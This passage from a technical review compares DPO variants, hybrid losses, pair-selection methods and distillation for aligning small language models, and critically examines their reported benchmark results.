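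The result concerns a loss close to the lowest the model can reach, which may not be close to zero. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of pairs are ranked wrongly. But real runs rarely get that low. Kruzhilov's 4B Qwen3 models finished with a validation loss of about 0.52, so up to 75% of pairs could be ranked wrongly.

Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the loss to zero produces correct rankings if the dataset is finite and free of contradictions, and if the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit. Large networks may come close to meeting these conditions on their training data, but human preference data is rarely free of contradictions.

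Their remedy is to demand a margin. If $u$ is the scaled margin and $\Phi$ the loss, training minimises $\Phi(u - \gamma)$ instead of $\Phi(u)$, so a pair keeps a substantial loss until the chosen answer leads by about $\gamma$. This gives the guarantee

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{\text{average of } \Phi(u - \gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

A model with limited capacity may be unable to reach the margin. Suppose it can separate two answers by at most $K$, and $K$ is smaller than $\gamma$. Even if it separates every pair by the full $K$, the guarantee cannot fall below

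$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(K - \gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

which Mohri and Zhong call the margin-capacity profile. The table gives its value for a model that can manage a separation of 2 when the loss demands 3.

| Loss | $\Phi(u)$ | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO (beta of 1) | $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ | 0.43 |
| Squared hinge, similar to IPO | $\max(0, 1-u)^2$ | 0.25 |
| Cubic hinge | $\max(0, 1-u)^3$ | 0.125 |

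On this basis they rank the cubic hinge first, then IPO and the squared hinge, then the logistic loss. This order reflects the strength of the guarantee, not the number of errors. A model that separates every pair by 2 in the right direction makes no ranking errors, whichever of these losses is used.

$K$ also depends little on parameter count. A small language model can produce very large score differences, and Mohri and Zhong accept that the profile matters less for models with unbounded outputs. They argue that the profile still applies in practice because fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, limits how far the scores can move.

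Wrong labels mislead the model more under the cubic loss than under the logistic loss, because the cubic loss gives much more weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label. When the model ranks a pair against the label by 5, the gradient of the cubic loss is 36 times as large as on a tied pair, while that of the logistic loss is only twice as large.

### DPO's stall at 71.6%

Mohri and Zhong tested their ordering by training Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a margin of 1. They used a rank-8 LoRA adapter to limit capacity and ran each loss five times for 550 steps. DPO stalled at a ranking accuracy of 71.6%, while IPO reached 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%.

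The order matches the theory, but the result is poor evidence that limited capacity held DPO back. Training used the same model and adapter size for all three losses, and the cubic hinge ranked almost every pair correctly, so the adapter had enough capacity. Something about the DPO loss or its settings kept training from using it. At the start of training, the cubic hinge with a margin of 1 has a gradient about 16 times as large as the logistic loss with a beta of 1, so DPO might have caught up with more steps or a higher learning rate.

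The 99.7% accuracy isn't necessarily a good result either. Mohri and Zhong don't state whether they measured it on training pairs or new ones. Near-perfect accuracy on new pairs is implausible, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled this kind of data. If these were training pairs, the model trained with the cubic hinge loss had probably memorised many mistaken labels, and DPO's 71.6% might be the better result.

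Mohri and Zhong also propose a practical loss, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which asks for a wider margin when the two answers differ more in meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \tau\, \Delta(y_w, y_l)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the answers, which they measured with a separate text-embedding model, and $\tau$ sets the scale. They chose a $\tau$ of about 3.4, which made the average margin 0.7, the same as the fixed margin they had tuned for SimPO. Two nearly synonymous answers with a distance of 0.05 then have a margin of 0.17, and two answers with a distance of 0.4 have a margin of 1.36.

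The table compares ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs. For both models, a pair is "distinct" if its distance is above the median and "similar" if it is below.

| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, similar | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, most similar fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
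| Qwen2.5 7B, similar | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

Most of SA-DPO's gains over DPO are about two points, but on the hardest pairs the gain is 11 points. In a test of written answers, a separate ranking model ranked the SA-DPO version of Qwen2.5 above the DPO version on 58.5% of 200 prompts. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Mohri and Zhong's explanation for the improvement is less convincing. They argue that SA-DPO stops a model from learning spurious differences between near-identical answers. But a test on 100 pairs of such answers found the opposite: SA-DPO separated them by about 6.3, and DPO by about 1.7. Plain DPO has no margin term, so SA-DPO requires at least as much separation on every pair. It is more lenient only when compared with a loss that has a fixed margin.

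Mohri and Zhong tested only 7B and 8B models, so they cannot show whether a smaller model benefits more from a margin or from a steeper loss. They limited capacity through the adapter, but a 1B model with all its weights trainable may behave differently. Li's poor results with SimPO below 7 billion parameters are a reason not to assume that margins help small models, although poorly chosen settings may explain those results.

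## Hybrid losses, adaptive regularisation and choice of pairs

Researchers have proposed many modifications to DPO, but most have tested them on models of about the same size. A modification that helps a model with half a billion parameters might help a large one just as much, in which case the benefit has little to do with limited capacity. Only two of the methods below come with a direct comparison across model sizes. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, improved relative to DPO as models grew. Selective DPO leaves out the hardest pairs, and smaller models did best when it left out more of them.

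### Why a chosen answer can lose probability

DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It happens because both answers depend on the same weights, so making one less likely can make the other less likely too.

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and let $s$ be DPO's gradient weight for the pair. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probabilities by about

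$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) = \eta\beta s\,\big(|g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) = \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2\big).$$

The first change minus the second is $\eta\beta s\,|g_w - g_l|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $|g_w|^2$. Suppose the two gradients point the same way and the rejected answer's gradient is 1.5 times as long. In units of $\eta\beta s|g_w|^2$, the log-probability of the chosen answer then falls by 0.5 and that of the rejected answer by 0.75. Pairs of similar answers are most at risk because their gradients overlap most.

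Whether this does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) summarises earlier work by Razin and colleagues, who found displacement harmless in many cases but catastrophic when probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. For instance, if both answers in a pair refuse a dangerous request, the probability they lose could go to an answer that complies.

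A narrow network has fewer dimensions in which to represent two answers differently, so the answers' gradients may overlap more and displacement may be worse in small models. This is a guess, because none of the experiments below measured displacement at several model sizes.

### Adding an SFT term

The obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping the chosen answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

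The extra term adds $\eta\lambda|g_w|^2$ to the change in the chosen answer's log-probability. In the example above, that log-probability rises if $\lambda$ is more than half of $\beta s$. At the start of training $s$ is 0.5, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1 any $\lambda$ above 0.025 is enough. As the model learns the pair, $s$ shrinks, so the same $\lambda$ becomes larger relative to $\beta s$.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports a test of this loss on Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback and values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the raw win rate at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability barely changed, from 55.9% to 56.3%.

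A gain of 1.8 points is about the size of the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the researchers chose the best of five weights on that same benchmark. The best-scoring weight, 0.03, also made the SFT term very weak. At a weight of 0.5, the SFT and DPO terms were about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is normal for a per-token average but far too low for a sum over a whole answer. If the average is over 200 tokens, a weight of 0.03 initially pushes up the probability of the chosen answer only about 3% as strongly as DPO does, at the beta of 0.01 that the baseline appears to have used. The larger weights did score worse, but the experiment is otherwise weak evidence about the effect of a substantial SFT term.

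### ORPO from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, went further and made SFT the main part of the loss. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) starts from a model that has not been through SFT, and it needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right).$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the preference part of the loss is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. A developer with little memory can avoid loading a reference model and running a separate training stage.

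Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT, RLHF and DPO on Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. ORPO beat SFT and RLHF at every size, and its win rate against DPO rose with model size.

The trend doesn't seem to continue. In the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues, ORPO scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with a 7B Mistral model, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, ORPO scored 12.2% and DPO scored 18.2%. These experiments used different data and a different judge, so they can't show where the advantage disappears. On school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, ORPO had the best average of the 20 DPO variants Li compared, but its lead was not significant.

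### Abilities lost despite the SFT term

An SFT term protects the answers it is applied to, which may not be the ones a developer cares about. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings with a length-normalised version of the hybrid loss. Writing $\ell$ for an answer's average log-probability per token, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})(y_w) - (\ell_\theta - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})(y_l)\big]\Big) - \lambda\, \ell_\theta(y_w), \qquad \beta = \lambda = 0.5.$$

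At the start of training, this SFT term pushed up the chosen answer's probability twice as hard as the preference term did, and the chosen answers kept their probability. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers, which ended up about a million times less likely per token than under the reference model.

Yuan then measured three abilities on 160 questions each, averaged over eight seeds. The starting point was the SFT checkpoint.

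| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.5 |
| Writing a tool call in JSON | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 |

Yuan decided in advance to count an ability as preserved only if the confidence intervals for the change stayed within five points of zero. Extraction met this criterion, the tool calls narrowly missed it because one interval reached −5.3, and the sorting task failed on every seed. Yuan calls this pattern a graded alignment tax in the paper's title.

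The preference data may explain this. About two thirds of the 549 training pairs had a chosen answer of roughly 200 words of analysis, while the sorting task requires a single label. Early in training, the model started inventing labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These format errors peaked at about 20% of answers and then fell to 11%, while the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% to 26%. But the model could still do the extraction task, which also had no training pairs of its own, so a mismatch in format can't be the full explanation. Yuan says that three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

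Partway through training, extraction appeared to fall to 62% under strict scoring, because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Counting such answers as correct put the score at 99%.

The SFT term may have prevented worse damage or may have caused some of it, since it also trains the model on long prose. Yuan didn't test training without it or at another model size. The damage is far greater than any in Li's experiments, where general test scores hardly moved at 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, but Li's general tests didn't require an exact output format. A developer who wants a small model to produce labels or JSON should test its ability to do so during training.

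### Pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

A hybrid loss keeps the chosen answer likely, but DPO can still ease off on a pair while the policy prefers the wrong answer. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference. Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), the main proposal in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, ignores the reference where it ranks the pair wrongly:

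$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

Suppose beta is 1, the reference has a difference of −3 and the policy has reached −1. The policy still prefers the rejected answer, but DPO's gradient weight has dropped to 0.12, compared with 0.73 under HyPO.

On Llama 3 8B, the basic version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO and 26.1% for DPO with the SFT term. A fuller version reached 34.7%, but it also used a fixed extra margin and a better reference model, already trained with SimPO. In all four main settings, this fuller version scored 0.6 to 4.5 points lower than the starting model on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark.

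HyPO seems likely to suit small models, because weaker reference models rank more pairs wrongly and HyPO treats only those pairs differently. Even a reference already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. But the published experiments cover only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Poor labels are also a risk, because HyPO pushes harder towards the mistake when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

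### Adjusting beta during training

Standard DPO uses the same beta for every pair throughout training. Adaptive regularisation varies beta during training, because pairs may differ in how far the model should be allowed to move from the reference model.

Beta-DPO, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, sets a new beta for each batch of pairs:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big].$$

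$\bar M$ is the batch's average scaled margin, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the batch's margin is 0.4 above the running average, beta rises by 20%. The idea is that the model has little left to learn from a pair with a very wide margin, so it should stay closer to its reference.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a batch mixes pairs of every kind, and that its average depends on how many pairs fit in memory at once. The second point matters on small hardware. Their alternative, epsilon-DPO, chooses a beta for each pair by estimating what a slightly different beta would have done.

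That sounds as if it requires training several models, but the formula for the best RLHF policy provides a shortcut. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the best policy for a beta of $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ satisfies

$$\log \pi^*_{\beta/(1+\varepsilon)} = (1+\varepsilon)\log \pi^*_\beta - \varepsilon \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \text{constant}.$$

Lee and colleagues apply this to the network's raw scores for each token, which makes it an approximation, and treat the current policy as if it were $\pi^*_\beta$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$ gives the policy for a slightly higher beta. DPO computes all the necessary scores anyway, so the model doesn't have to process the pair again. The method then compares the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, in log-probability, under the three policies:

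$$\tilde\beta = \begin{cases} \beta/(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if a lower beta gives a wider lead,} \\ \beta/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if a higher beta gives a wider lead,} \\ \beta & \text{if there is no steady trend.} \end{cases}$$

The constraint loosens in the first case, because moving further from the reference model would separate the answers better, and tightens in the second. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step.

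On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 40.3% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, beta-DPO 43.4% and epsilon-DPO 46.4%. Beta-DPO's raw win rate was barely higher than DPO's (38.2% against 37.9%), while epsilon-DPO's was 44.9%. The beta-DPO and DPO figures come from other teams' papers, so these are not controlled comparisons.

The two methods also move beta in opposite directions. Beta-DPO raises it for pairs with wide margins, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which their rule raises beta have narrower margins, on average, than those for which it lowers beta. The higher beta gives these uncertain pairs a larger gradient. If both methods improve on DPO, it is unlikely that both explanations are right, and some of the benefit may come from a better average beta than the baseline's.

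The only evidence on a smaller model is from Gemma 2 2B, which Lee and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They ran DPO and epsilon-DPO with four starting betas from 0.01 to 0.5. The best epsilon-DPO run beat the best DPO run, according to an AI ranking model. It also needed to depart less from the reference model than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model at intervals during training. Sweeping beta makes this a fairer test than the one at 8B, but the data and judge differ, so we can't tell whether the smaller model gained more.

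In theory, a small model could gain less, because the shortcut assumes that the current policy is close to the best one for its beta, and a policy with too little capacity never gets close. Lee and colleagues suspect that the policy is also too far from the best one early in training, when a large $\varepsilon$ tended to lower performance.

### A hinge loss at half a billion parameters

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, designed their losses for small models. They started from APO-zero, a relative of DPO that pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately. With $r$ for an answer's log-ratio, its loss is

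$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l).$$

They argue that the logistic function keeps training on answers that the model has already learned, which wastes a small model's effort. Their APO-hinge-zero switches an answer off once it has moved far enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-hinge-zero}} = \max(0,\, 1 - \beta r_w) + \max(0,\, 1 + \beta r_l).$$

At their beta of 0.1, that happens when the log-ratio reaches 10 for the chosen answer or −10 for the rejected one. SA-DPO also uses a margin, but varies it with how much the two answers differ in meaning.

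They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each loss and tested it on the first version of AlpacaEval, against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| APO-hinge-zero, smoothed | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Margin-sigmoid | 31.1% | 13.9% |

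APO-hinge-zero beat APO-zero by 2.0 points and DPO by 1.6. Each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so neither gap is reliable. After length adjustment, APO-hinge-zero is only 0.7 points ahead of the untrained model. Yao and colleagues used standard settings for the existing methods and tuned their own only lightly, so the table has no well-tuned DPO baseline.

Their explanation for the gain also conflicts with something they noticed during training. They credit the hinge with skipping easy pairs, but they report that the small model's log-ratios rarely reached the cut-off. While both answers are short of it, the loss is simply

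$$2 - \beta\,(r_w - r_l),$$

so every pair gets the same weight, whether the model has learned it or not. It also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, as DPO's does, and no longer protects the chosen answer separately. This is close to the unweighted loss that Rafailov and colleagues found could wreck a model's output, though here the cut-off eventually limits it.

Yao and colleagues' other proposal, the margin-sigmoid loss, also drops pairs that the model has learned, but it left the model below its starting score. They attribute this to dropping easy pairs, which they say a small model needs to learn the basics. Skipping easy pairs can't explain both APO-hinge-zero's success and margin-sigmoid's failure unless the two losses also differ in some other way. They tested no other model size, so their results give no evidence that APO-hinge-zero suits small models in particular.

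### Pairs that are too hard for the model

A developer can also leave the loss alone and change the data. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are beyond a given model's capacity and that training on them does harm. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who measured over-optimisation at OpenAI.)

They first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step from which each model consistently ranked the pair correctly by a clear margin. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs, which used four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and different samples of training data.

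Tracking every pair at every step is expensive, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper measure. It splits the data in half, trains a model with DPO on each half and records that model's loss on the pairs in the other half:

$$\mathrm{VL}(x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

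where $\hat\pi$ is the model that has not seen the pair. Three different splits give each pair three scores, and their average is its difficulty. The final model then trains only on the easiest pairs, from easy to hard. The six extra models add up to three full passes through the data, which is affordable for a small model but triples or quadruples the bill for a large one.

For four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it in random order, even though Gao and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for the random order. The order of the easy pairs made little difference. Mislabelling did not explain the harm from the hard pairs, since reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset did not help.

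The key experiment for small models used Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. The 3B model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14B model did best on the easiest 81%.

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy for DPO should depend on model size, but there is another possible explanation. Training on a larger share of the data also means more updates. Small models may peak earlier because they over-optimise sooner, as the one-billion-parameter Pythia model did, and not because the remaining pairs are too hard. Comparing equal numbers of updates on easy and hard pairs at each size would distinguish between these explanations. Gao and colleagues also estimated the best shares from the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results, and they give no margin of error.

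How difficult a pair is depends partly on the model. When Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs that a 3B model had ranked by difficulty, the 7B model improved, but slightly less than with its own ranking.

Leaving out hard pairs can also hide a failure instead of repairing it. For example, the one-parameter policy that learned to give short answers to both casual and technical questions has a loss of 0.29 on every casual pair and 1.39 on every technical one, so Selective DPO would discard the technical pairs first. The policy would then learn the casual preference even more strongly. Its average score might well rise, since most questions are casual, but its answers to technical questions would get worse.

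### Training on hard pairs with SFT

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that DPO handles hard pairs badly, but they think a model can still learn from the chosen answers. They measure difficulty without training any models, by the gap between the ratings $s_w$ and $s_l$ that an AI judge gave the two answers. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with a clear gap and SFT on the rest:

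$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} & \text{if } s_w - s_l \ge \tau, \\ -\dfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) & \text{if } s_w - s_l < \tau. \end{cases}$$

Unlike the hybrid losses above, this method never applies both terms to the same pair. The model trains first on the DPO pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then on the SFT pairs. Pairs with nearly equal ratings are the most likely to cause displacement, and SFT can't lower the chosen answer's probability in that way because it doesn't push the rejected answer down.

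The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues used a different judge from the other papers here, so these scores can be compared only with each other.

| Training | Pairs used for SFT | Adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 0 | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
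| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The lowest threshold gave a clear gain, but the method is fragile. With half the pairs in the SFT stage, the raw win rate fell far below the starting model's. The argument for keeping hard pairs therefore depends on about 12% of the data and on a threshold that scored best on the test itself. On Arena-Hard, the same MixDPO model had a win rate of 16.6%, against 20.4% for DPO. MixDPO gave smaller gains with a 7B Mistral model (5.1% to 7.7%, adjusted for length) and a 7B Qwen2.5 model (2.4% to 3.5%).

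The disagreement with Gao and colleagues is smaller than it looks, partly because the two groups define a hard pair differently. Even when two answers have very different ratings, a model may not be able to detect what makes one better, for example when the worse answer contains a subtle factual error. Such a pair counts as easy under MixDPO's definition but hard under Selective DPO's. Both groups found that DPO does better without the pairs they call hard, but they disagree about whether to discard them.

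Pang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their idea might suit smaller models, because Li found that SFT beat DPO on mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters, where the model had more to learn from a good answer. But it might fail if a final stage of SFT damages small models more easily than large ones.

They also found that training from easy to hard pairs worked better than a random order, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the order hardly mattered once the hard pairs had been removed. Evidence from very small models is limited and mixed. In student reports from a Stanford course that used Qwen2.5-0.5B, one curriculum (a planned order of training pairs) helped and another did not.

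### Two DPO baselines for the same models

Several of these gains depend on which DPO run is used as the baseline. Gao and colleagues took their DPO scores from the SimPO paper, as did Lee and colleagues. The HyPO paper reports tests of DPO on the same base models with much the same data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Remedy and model | DPO in the SimPO paper | DPO in the HyPO paper | Remedy |
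|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO, Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Selective DPO, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Epsilon-DPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 35.1% | 35.6% |
| Epsilon-DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 40.9% | 46.4% |

Against the second baseline, Selective DPO's gain on Llama shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.6, and epsilon-DPO's gain on Mistral shrinks from 8.8 to 0.5. The other two gains are still 4.5 and 5.5 points. The starting checkpoints and software differed, so the second baseline isn't necessarily the right one. It also wasn't thoroughly tuned, because the HyPO paper made only a small search and picked the run with the lowest validation loss, a rule that worked badly for Mahadik and colleagues.

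Two versions of plain DPO can differ by up to eight points, which is more than most of the improvements in this literature. This problem is likely to be worse below seven billion parameters, where the gains are smaller and fewer teams have published a baseline. A developer working with a small model would do better to use the first few runs to tune DPO's learning rate and beta before adopting any of these losses.

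## Training a small model from a larger aligned one

A different loss or a better selection of pairs still gives a small model only one label per pair. A larger model that has already been through preference training can supply far more information through distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs or probabilities of a larger teacher. Distillation has beaten DPO in several small models, and both Alibaba and Mistral use it to train theirs. Despite this success, much of the evidence suggests that small models also have the capacity to learn from preferences directly.

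### What a teacher adds to a preference pair

Suppose a judge rejects an answer because it contains a wrong date. The label doesn't show where the fault is. DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its good sentences, so the model needs many such pairs to learn that the dates mattered.

A teacher model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each position. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position of a 200-token answer yields 10,000 numbers, whereas a preference label provides at most one bit. Not all of this is new information about preferences. If the teacher was trained on the same preference pairs, the student receives what the teacher generalised from them, aided by the larger model's broader knowledge.

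### DCKD and ADPA

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, developed two ways to pass on this signal. (They are not the Gao and colleagues behind Selective DPO, or those who measured over-optimisation at OpenAI.) Both methods first train the teacher and the student with SFT on the same 10,000 examples, then train the teacher with DPO on preference pairs.

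In dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD), the student copies the DPO-trained teacher on both answers in each pair. With $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ for that teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) + \alpha \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The two constraints are the KL terms, one for each answer. When trained on the rejected answer, the student learns which tokens the teacher would put next at each position, rather than learning to write the answer itself. The teacher may give a low probability to the token that actually follows.

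DCKD transfers everything the teacher does, whether or not it has to do with preferences. Advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA) tries to isolate what DPO changed. It keeps a copy of the teacher from before DPO, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and compares the two versions. For a possible next token $a$, after the prompt and the text so far $s$, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

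This is DPO's log-ratio for a single token, taken from the teacher instead of the student. The student writes its own answer $\hat y$ to each prompt, and both versions of the teacher score every position in it. The student then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \gamma \sum_{t} \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}.$$

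An invented position with three possible next tokens shows how this differs from copying.

| Next token | Teacher before DPO | Teacher after DPO | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.41 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

A student that copies the final teacher will still choose the first token most often. ADPA pushes it towards the second, the only token that DPO made more likely. On its own, the ADPA term would lead the student to put all its probability on the second token, because a weighted average of log-ratios is highest when all the weight is on the largest, but the SFT term limits this shift. In a 1.8-billion-parameter student, quality began to fall once $\gamma$ passed 3, which Gao and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation.

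A third version, ADPA+, trains the student with DCKD first and then with ADPA.

### Results from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues trained four student models: two of H2O's Danube models from a Mistral teacher with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B from Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 2 7B from Llama 2 13B. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of ten after training on DPO-MIX-7K, a small preference dataset. The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting student and its teacher ADPA+ closed, as a share of that gap.

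| Student | Start | SFT | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3 500M | 2.54 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 | 25% |
| Danube2 1.8B | 3.80 | 3.97 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.26 | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 | 59% |

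ADPA+ had the best score at every size, both here and on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The baselines also included six other distillation methods, and one of them, DPKD, came close at 1.8B with a score of 4.34. On AlpacaEval, each student was compared with the ADPA-trained student of the same size. The DPO students won between 29% and 35% of these comparisons, while the ADPA+ students won 49% at 500M, 54% at 1B, 61% at 1.8B and 60% at 7B.

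The baselines might have performed better with more tuning. Gao and colleagues tried six values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but used settings from the original papers for the other methods. Mahadik and colleagues' results show how much worse DPO can perform when its settings are not retuned.

The paper's data give mixed support to the idea that DPO fails because a model is small. Its opening comparison suggests that DPO works less well in small models. DPO raised the Mistral teacher's MT-Bench score by 0.34 and the 1.8B student's by 0.07, but lowered the 500M student's by 0.02. However, this comparison leaves out Llama 2 7B, which gained only 0.03, less than the 1.8B and 1B students. On HelpSteer2, the gains rise with size, from −0.02 at 500M to 0.25 at 7B.

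Other abilities hardly changed. The 1B student's average across six general tests rose from 42.0 to 43.0 with ADPA+, mostly because of a five-point gain on TruthfulQA. The student learned some of the teacher's style of answering but not its skill at arithmetic. The student's score on school mathematics fell from 6.8% to 5.2%, although the teacher scored 48%.

### Which parts of the signal matter

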